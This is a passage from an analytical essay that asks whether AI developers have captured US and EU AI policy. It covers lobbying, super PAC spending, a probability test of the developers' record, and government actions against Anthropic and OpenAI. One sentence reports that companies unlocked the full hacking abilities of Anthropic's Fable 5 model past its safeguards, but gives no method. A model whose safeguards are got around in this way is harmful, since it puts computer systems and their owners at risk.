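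Two further proposals followed in 2026, neither of them a statute. In March the White House sent Congress a framework that again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

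Colorado is the only place where the pressure may have worked. Its 2024 law covered high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. Musk's company xAI sued to block it, as did the Justice Department. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the legislature, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

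Congress has come closest to preemption with the bipartisan proposals by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Unions and consumer advocates objected to their June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

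Their FRONTIER Act is narrower than the executive actions. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, or states' own purchasing. On November 19, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum and states may demand more.

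Suppose the federal law required an incident report within 15 days. Ordinary preemption would release a developer from New York's 72-hour deadline, but a federal floor would leave that deadline in place, so the developer would gain almost nothing in New York. A state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another could still cause a dispute, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law is "more protective".

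By the end of November 2026, none of the proposals had become law. In January the matter passes to a House with a Democratic majority. Even before the election, OpenAI was promoting its economic policy ideas in the states because they had a better chance there than in Congress, Lehane said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

Anthropic has done better in this fight, but it hasn't got everything it wants either. The group it funds "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", in words Bond and McDaniel quote. Congress hasn't frozen the state laws, but it also hasn't passed the federal transparency standard Anthropic has asked for.

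### Binding rules in Europe, with a delay

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. As governments and the European Parliament began to add some, OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. If the act had classed every general-purpose model as high-risk, developers would have faced all the duties meant for uses such as hiring or medical devices.

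The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, with specific duties for developers of foundation models. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. The strongest resistance came late, in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter treatment, and their governments hoped they would become European rivals to OpenAI.

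The negotiators settled on two levels of duties in December 2023. The heavier ones apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI avoided automatic high-risk status for its models but still faced binding rules. Developers that publish their models openly, as Meta and Mistral often did, won an exemption from some documentation duties, except for models with systemic risk. The industry did not get the voluntary system that the three governments had proposed.

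The companies had more success with delay. In June 2025 a trade association representing Google and Meta urged EU leaders to pause the act. A week later more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The latest start dates would be December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The EU legislature has since amended the act to delay these duties.

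The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, so frontier developers didn't get a pause where it would have helped them most. Digital rights groups opposed the delay to other rules as a concession to industry. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards weren't ready, which made compliance difficult. But that justification would be weaker if companies had deliberately slowed work on the standards, as some participants in the European committee suspected.

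### The Bores race

Candidates' chances of winning affect which laws Congress is willing to pass. Leading the Future tried to keep Alex Bores out of Congress after he sponsored the RAISE Act. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

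Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to a tracker of technology money cited by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). About $15 million of that support came from Public First, the network that Anthropic helps fund. The other large spender was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who gave $10 million to a super PAC for his former aide Micah Lasher. Gothamist puts all outside spending in the race at more than $39 million.

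Lasher won the Democratic primary on June 23 with 39.04% of the vote to Bores's 35.01%, according to the nearly complete count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had paid to defeat Bores, so it got the result it wanted. But like Bores, Lasher supports AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

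It's also unclear whether the money caused the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. By his account, the attack made Bores famous and almost put him in Congress. Calvin is not neutral, and $19 million of advertising in support of Bores must have helped too. But Lasher was the favourite anyway, so Leading the Future probably doesn't deserve the credit for Bores's defeat.

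The campaign might still have worked as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator may not care that Lasher agrees with Bores, only that Bores sponsored an AI bill, faced $8 million in attacks and lost. Another may notice the $19 million and conclude that sponsoring an AI bill attracts wealthy supporters.

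One result from the same day suggests that the warning didn't frighten everyone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate.

### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported a good first night for Leading the Future and mixed results for Public First. In the Illinois primaries two weeks later, the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" (Fortune, 2026).

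In the general election, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on her, by Stan's count. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow thinks opposition to data centres helped shape several important races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

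The most quoted figure for the industry's losses is White's (2026) finding, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But three of those losses, in Ohio, Texas and one Wisconsin district, involved only crypto money, including $64 million in Ohio. AI groups had spent money in the other nine races. Their side lost six and won two, and in the remaining race, in North Carolina, AI groups had taken opposite sides.

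The groups on "their side" had different results. Leading the Future spent money on two of the nine races, in South Carolina and North Carolina, and its candidates lost both. Public First spent money on three. It was on the winning side in Nebraska and Colorado, but a Republican it had helped in an Alabama primary lost in November. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, had most of the remaining losses. These numbers are very small, and some of the money went to primaries that the candidates won.

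Both networks can claim a better record by counting safe seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who were likely to win without help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much safe seats can distort the win rate of the crypto network Fairshake. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake could therefore advertise a success rate of about 92%, even though its money might have mattered only in the competitive races.

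Giving to safe candidates may still be useful to a donor, because a senator who was always going to win may remember who contributed when she votes on preemption next year. But such donations can't turn an opponent into a supporter. In October Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and the election results a few weeks later were consistent with his view.

### The record so far

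In the table below, a win means the developer got most of what it had publicly asked for in a contest, a loss means it got little or nothing, and mixed means something in between. OpenAI, Google and Meta share a column because their positions were usually close. The two election rows show results for the super PAC networks rather than the companies.

| Contest | Outcome | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Anthropic |
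|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Win | Loss |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Loss | Win |
| SB 53, 2025 | Enacted without audits | Mixed | Win |
| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Enacted, then weakened | Mixed | Win |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Signed, but can't cancel state laws | Mixed | Mixed |
| Preemption in Congress, 2026 | No law by the end of November | Loss | Mixed |
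| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding, but not automatically high-risk | Mixed | No clear position |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Granted | Win (Google and Meta) | No clear position |
| Bores primary, 2026 | Bores lost to another RAISE Act sponsor | Mixed (Leading the Future) | Mixed (Public First) |
| November midterms, 2026 | Democrats won Congress | Loss (Leading the Future) | Mixed (Public First) |

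Several of these scores are debatable. Anthropic supported SB 1047 only cautiously, so the veto may not have disappointed it much. Musk doesn't fit either column, since he supported SB 1047 and his company later sued Colorado. The fight over preemption in Congress isn't finished, so that loss could still be reversed.

Most of the developers' clear wins came from stopping or postponing something. When OpenAI, Google and Meta needed Congress to pass a law, they failed. We would expect this from Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy is hard to change, and it suggests that a veto is weaker evidence of an industry's power than a new statute would be.

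### How likely would this record be under capture?

A simple calculation can show whether a record like this one is compatible with assured outcomes. Suppose an industry wins 5 of 8 contests. If capture gives it a 95% chance of winning each time, and the contests don't affect each other, the probability of exactly five wins is the number of ways to choose which five it won, multiplied by the chance of five wins and three losses:

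56 × 0.95^5 × 0.05^3 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

If developers have an even chance of winning each contest, the same calculation gives 56 × 0.5^8, or about 22%. The record is therefore about 40 times as likely with even chances as with a 95% chance of winning. The 95% is only an assumption about what "assured" means, but it seems fair.

The elections are poor tests of whether developers get the laws they want, so we start with the eight policy contests. OpenAI, Google and Meta won two, lost two and had mixed results in four. The answer depends heavily on how we count the mixed results.

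| Treatment of the four mixed results | Record | Probability if each win is 95% likely | Probability if each contest is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as losses | 2 of 8 | about 1 in 2.5 million | 10.9% |
| Count two as wins, two as losses | 4 of 8 | 0.04% | 27.3% |
| Leave them out | 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| Count all as wins | 6 of 8 | 5.1% | 10.9% |

The hypothesis of even fights explains the record better in every row, but in the last row only by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence. Adding the two elections, and again counting every mixed result as a win, gives seven wins in ten. The probability of that record is 1.0% under the hypothesis of assured victory and 11.7% under that of even fights, so the elections make assured victory look less plausible.

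The calculation doesn't show that the fights are even, because it compares only two possibilities. A developer could have a great deal of influence without being sure of winning. If its chance of winning each fight were 75%, the probability of six wins in eight would be 31%, higher than under either of the other assumptions. So the record counts against near-certainty, but on the generous coding it fits an industry that usually gets its way.

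Small edits to the list can even change which explanation looks better. If we drop the 2026 preemption fight because Congress hasn't finished with it, and keep counting mixed results as wins, the record becomes six wins in seven fights. That record has a probability of 26% if developers are nearly certain to win each fight and 5% if the fights are even.

The calculation also assumes that the contests are independent, which is plainly false. Wiener wrote SB 53 because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul borrowed from SB 53 to rewrite the RAISE Act. Trump signed his executive order after Congress had twice failed to pass preemption. The ten rows therefore contain much less information than ten unrelated contests would. If we treat the three federal contests as one campaign that the developers are losing, and count the mixed results elsewhere as wins, they have five wins in six. The probability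 of that record is 23% if developers are nearly certain to win each contest and 9% if each is an even fight.

Another difficulty is deciding whose wins to count. Pooling companies that wanted opposite things can misleadingly produce what looks like overwhelming evidence of capture. When the Senate removed the moratorium, for example, Anthropic won and OpenAI, Google and Meta lost. If "industry" wins whenever at least one developer does, and a mixed result counts as a win, industry has won all eight policy contests. The probability of that is 66% if industry is nearly certain to win each contest and 0.4% if each is an even fight.

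Anthropic has a better record than its rivals, with three wins, one loss and two mixed results in the six policy contests where it had a clear position. Few people would infer that it has captured the government, since it is the developer asking for more regulation. A simpler explanation is that it waits to see which bills are likely to succeed before backing them, which can produce an impressive record without changing any of the bills. It endorsed SB 53 only when the bill was close to passing, and welcomed the RAISE Act once Hochul had agreed to sign it.

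Public requests are an unreliable measure of what companies want. Axios suggests that AI companies can propose sweeping policies "knowing they're unlikely to go anywhere" and still claim to have warned Washington. When a bold federal proposal of this kind fails, it counts as a defeat but does the company little harm. Alternatively, a company might ask for complete preemption hoping to get half of it.

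Diluted laws are the hardest to classify as wins or losses. A developer that opposed the RAISE Act may have spent its money very well even though the act became law, if its lobbying removed the ban on dangerous releases and nine-tenths of the maximum fine. The same may be true of SB 53, which lost its audit requirement. If lobbying produced both changes, these two results should count as wins. If the other two mixed results are losses, the record is four wins in eight, which is still far from reliable success. A better assessment would measure how far each law moved from its first draft and who moved it, instead of counting wins and losses.

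The list also leaves out bills that nobody introduced and small clauses that no journalist noticed, and developers may win many of these. A list of famous fights probably understates their success, because a fight becomes famous when somebody powerful is resisting. Fairshake's easy races had the opposite effect on its record. A random sample of everything developers ask for would be a much fairer test. Baumgartner and colleagues drew a sample like this for lobbying in general, but nobody has yet drawn one for AI.

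## How much of the state is affected?

Nearly every contest in that record was about AI rules, where one would look for regulatory capture. State capture should affect more of the state. Dávid-Barrett looks for it in how a government makes and applies policy, and in whether anyone can still hold that government to account. She doesn't expect captors to use every mechanism in every country, so a few gaps in the evidence on AI wouldn't rule out state capture, though many gaps would make the label hard to defend.

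### Beyond the AI rules

The developers lobby on many issues besides AI safety, including copyright, cloud computing and export controls. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI published an industrial policy paper whose ideas included tax reform and a four-day working week, according to Axios.

Lobbying on a wide range of topics is weak evidence of state capture, though. A steelmaker also lobbies on electricity, tariffs and tax, because all three affect what it costs to make steel. A better sign of state capture would be a developer that could settle such questions against the wishes of other large industries. Lobbying on tax and copyright doesn't show that a developer can do this. On trade, Anthropic has asked for stricter export controls, and in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic itself.

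Energy and land are better candidates, because data centres need a lot of both. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) adds that the White House expedites permits for "favored infrastructure". The AI Now Institute alleges exclusive land deals with the biggest AI firms. Testing that claim would require knowing who else wanted the land and on what terms the government refused them.

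Outside Washington, the companies that build data centres have often been losing. The American Prospect reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, matching the total for all of 2025. More than 800 groups in 49 states now organise against data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed, and New York's legislature sent one to its governor.

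The industry has so much trouble with county boards that it has presumably not captured American land policy. But delayed projects may still go ahead, and building on federal land could let companies avoid some local opposition. The federal deals therefore deserve more attention than they have had.

### Contracts and appointments

Dávid-Barrett considers public procurement one of the main tools of state capture. It accounts for about 30% of public spending in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so whoever controls it can steer a lot of money to their friends. In Brazil, a coalition of parties in congress traded its votes for the right to decide who ran ministries and state companies. Those bodies then gave overpriced contracts to the construction firm Odebrecht, which paid kickbacks to the officials and parties involved.

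In the best-known AI contracts, by contrast, the Pentagon behaved like a powerful customer, setting the terms and finding a developer willing to meet them. In early 2026 it wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced its own deal for classified work and accepted much the same wording Anthropic had rejected.

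Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* mentions that California Governor Newsom's office has promoted a "partnership" that gives state agencies and local governments half-price access to Claude. Unlike an Odebrecht contract, a discount saves the state money, at least at first. It could still give Anthropic influence if agencies came to depend on Claude, which is the loop that Späth and Molinero Junior describe. That would take years to show. It would also help to know whether California invited other developers to make an offer.

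Appointments give the state capture label more support. David Sacks, an investor with many AI holdings, was the president's adviser on AI until March 2026, and executives and investors fill most seats on the president's council of science and technology advisers. Dávid-Barrett points out that a well-chosen appointee needs no instructions because he can work out what his patrons want, which makes improper influence very hard to prove. But Sacks owed his job to the president, and after leaving it he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to form a cartel. His appointment is better evidence of technology investors' influence than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

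The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is a similar case. Its chair under President Biden, Lina Khan, had tried to restrain the largest technology companies. Ismail notes that Elon Musk announced before the 2024 election that Khan would be fired. The American Prospect argues that the industry's leaders removed her by replacing her boss, and that there has since been little antitrust enforcement against the largest platforms. The AI Now Institute cites a WIRED report that the administration has also deleted blog posts about AI from Khan's time. These changes suit the companies, but almost any Republican president would have chosen a new chair. A critic alleging capture would therefore need evidence of how Trump picked Khan's successor and what he asked the successor to do.

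The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 involves developers more directly in applying policy. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes its provisions. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Developers then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It directs the Treasury and other agencies to design the whole framework "with AI developers", and mentions no other group.

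Just Security argues that the leading firms could use this arrangement to keep the most advanced models within a small circle and shut out competitors. That would be a fairly serious case of capture, but it would concern only AI models and the companies that make them. Dávid-Barrett herself equates control over how a government applies policy with agency capture. "Regulatory capture" is therefore enough to describe this case, and the wider term "state capture" isn't needed.

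### Prosecutors, courts and critics

On January 9, 2026, the attorney general set up the task force that Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's founding memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), names three grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The memo also requires the task force to consult several White House officials about which laws to challenge, and the first listed is the special adviser for AI and crypto. Sacks, an investor in AI companies, held that post at the time and so had a formal role in that choice.

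The administration first went to court against a state AI law in Colorado, where it joined a case that Musk's company xAI had filed on April 9. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination by race or sex while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. LexBlog reports that Colorado's attorney general, a Democrat, agreed to suspend enforcement while the legislature rewrote the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), the new version left out the diversity provision and the required bias audits.

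The outcome suited xAI, but the department's argument reflected the administration's campaign against diversity policies much more than any request from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Minnesota has resisted xAI's challenge to its law, which bans websites and apps from letting users "nudify" pictures of people with AI and carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on whether the court should block the law. The judge refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

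The captured prosecutors Dávid-Barrett describes are mostly officials who bury investigations into the captors. The task force instead attacks laws, which leaves state attorneys general with less to enforce but still free to investigate. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes coordinated suits that attorneys general from eight states filed on October 14, 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. California sued a month later. Even the Justice Department now has a second task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

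State legislatures don't seem to have been deterred either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association, found interest in such laws in both parties.

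Captors also try to disable civil society groups, and OpenAI's critics accuse it of attempting this. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. Encode had three full-time employees and was one of the groups behind SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI used the subpoena to request all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

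Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, received one too. He said it amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Particle News, a news summary site, reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, six of which had no part in the Musk case.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was secretly funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. He also said subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit and delivery by a sheriff's deputy is standard. According to The Decoder, Kwon said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Encode denied receiving any money from Musk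 and declined to hand over documents.

Kwon's explanation accounts fairly well for the questions about Musk, but not for why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a California bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Even on Calvin's account, OpenAI didn't need to control any part of the state to do this, because anyone in a lawsuit can issue subpoenas. The episode is better evidence of a company's willingness to pressure small critics than of captured courts. It didn't stop the bill, but it may lead other groups to decide that working on an AI law isn't worth the legal fees.

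### When the government gives the orders

If developers controlled the federal government, it ought to treat them gently. In 2026 it repeatedly did the opposite.

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied that label to an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's executives thought the label could cost the company billions of dollars.

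The courts have partly protected Anthropic. On March 26 a federal judge in California blocked one of the orders, writing that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to CGTN (2026). In August a judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. But Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under another statute, and in September the Pentagon was keeping the label, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

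The Commerce Department went further on June 12, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The administration said it feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Fable's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

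Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign research teams to address the government's concerns. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might not want a company whose products the government could switch off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls.

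Anthropic also gained from the settlement. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to score the severity of safeguard failures, and hoped this would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". Coercion and regulatory capture can therefore happen in the same negotiation, since a company that the government had just punished could help write the standard for its competitors.

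In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The company complied without an order, giving the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government had stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. After further tests by the Commerce Department, OpenAI got permission in early July for a wide release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

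The most recent case is less clear. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they didn't announce a pause. That suggests they have some room to refuse, or at least to bargain.

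These episodes are strong evidence against capture of the executive branch as a whole. They are weaker evidence against capture of a particular rule, since a company that loses to the Pentagon can still win a clause from Congress a few months later. They also may not show that the government acted improperly. It is normal for a state to restrict a product that helps people break into computers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the government, but concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Its main complaint is that the government acted in secret, without published criteria or a law that authorised the restriction.

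### Capture led by politicians

Research on state capture has long included cases in which politicians lead the capture. Dávid-Barrett writes that in many recent examples, including Hungary under Viktor Orbán and Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, political leaders seem to drive the process more than business does. They want to stay in power or avoid prosecution, and companies give them support in exchange for contracts, permits or protection. Russia changed from capture led by business to capture led by politicians. In the 1990s oligarchs captured the privatisation of state property, but once Vladimir Putin took office, he decided which of them could keep the benefits.

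The American Prospect describes something like this in Trump's treatment of technology companies, with "a contract for the compliant, and an equity stake for the favored". The equity stake is the government's 10% share of Intel, a chip maker. Just Security argues that the administration governs by controlling access to things companies need, so that it can reward allies and punish enemies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by Anthropic's models and were continuing their feud with the company.

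Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic offers some support for this. OpenAI's president had given millions to a super PAC that shares the administration's dislike of state AI laws, and Altman had given to the inaugural committee. Anthropic's chief executive declined to back Trump. OpenAI then received a polite request and limited use of its model for about 12 days, while Anthropic received an order that kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

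But the cases differ in other ways. Anthropic had already released Fable to the public when other companies found the flaw. OpenAI showed the government its model in advance, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so officials had less reason to compel it. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6, which it might not have done if it were simply rewarding its friends. And politician-led capture requires the leaders to gain something from it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which his family had invested, but it doesn't claim that this has happened.

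Since all three kinds of capture can produce the same friendly rule, it helps to ask what else each would lead us to expect.

| What to look for | Regulatory capture | State capture by developers | Capture led by politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions shift | AI rules | AI rules, and also contracts, appointments and oversight | Whatever the leader can offer or withhold |
| Who sets the terms | Developers | Developers | The leader and his officials |
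| A developer defies the president | It may still get its way on technical rules | It usually wins | It loses contracts or permission to sell |
| A new president takes office | The favourable rules mostly remain | The developers keep their hold on the state | Different companies do well |

The third row fits the events of 2026 best under politician-led capture, although courts have been willing to rule for Anthropic, which limits how far any leader can take it. Records of how officials reached their decisions would be much stronger evidence. The June order would look like rough but ordinary regulation if messages inside the Commerce Department were mainly about hacking risks, and like punishment if they were about Anthropic's politics. Messages from a competitor asking for the order would suggest that companies led the capture.

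The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't compare how it treats each developer. Starting in January, the new Democratic majority in Congress could demand the documents. Changes in the developers' donations may also be informative, because companies that gave mainly for protection should start giving to whoever can protect them next, even if their views on AI policy stay the same.

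### The same test in Europe

In the European Union, developers' known influence is much more confined to the AI rules. They and their allies sought lighter duties for general-purpose models and a delay to the rules for high-risk uses, had private workshops on the code of practice, and may have slowed work on the technical standards. None of this required control over courts, budgets or appointments. The Ombudsman was free to investigate how the Commission handled the standards and the energy data.

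The European Commission would also find it harder than the White House does to quietly reward one developer and punish another. The AI Act sets out what the Commission's AI Office may do and caps its fines, and a company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. When the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it used the same formal procedure for both.

Politicians took the lead when France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which would have helped French and German developers. But these governments were pursuing industrial policy in open negotiations with other states and the European Parliament, and they lost.

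The comparison makes the EU look somewhat better than it should, because EU institutions have fewer powers to capture. The EU has no army to supply with AI, and national governments control most public contracts, planning permission, police and prosecutors. A developer that wanted favours of that kind would seek them from a national government, such as France's or Germany's. EU membership doesn't prevent the capture of national governments, since Orbán's Hungary, one of Dávid-Barrett's main examples, was a member throughout.
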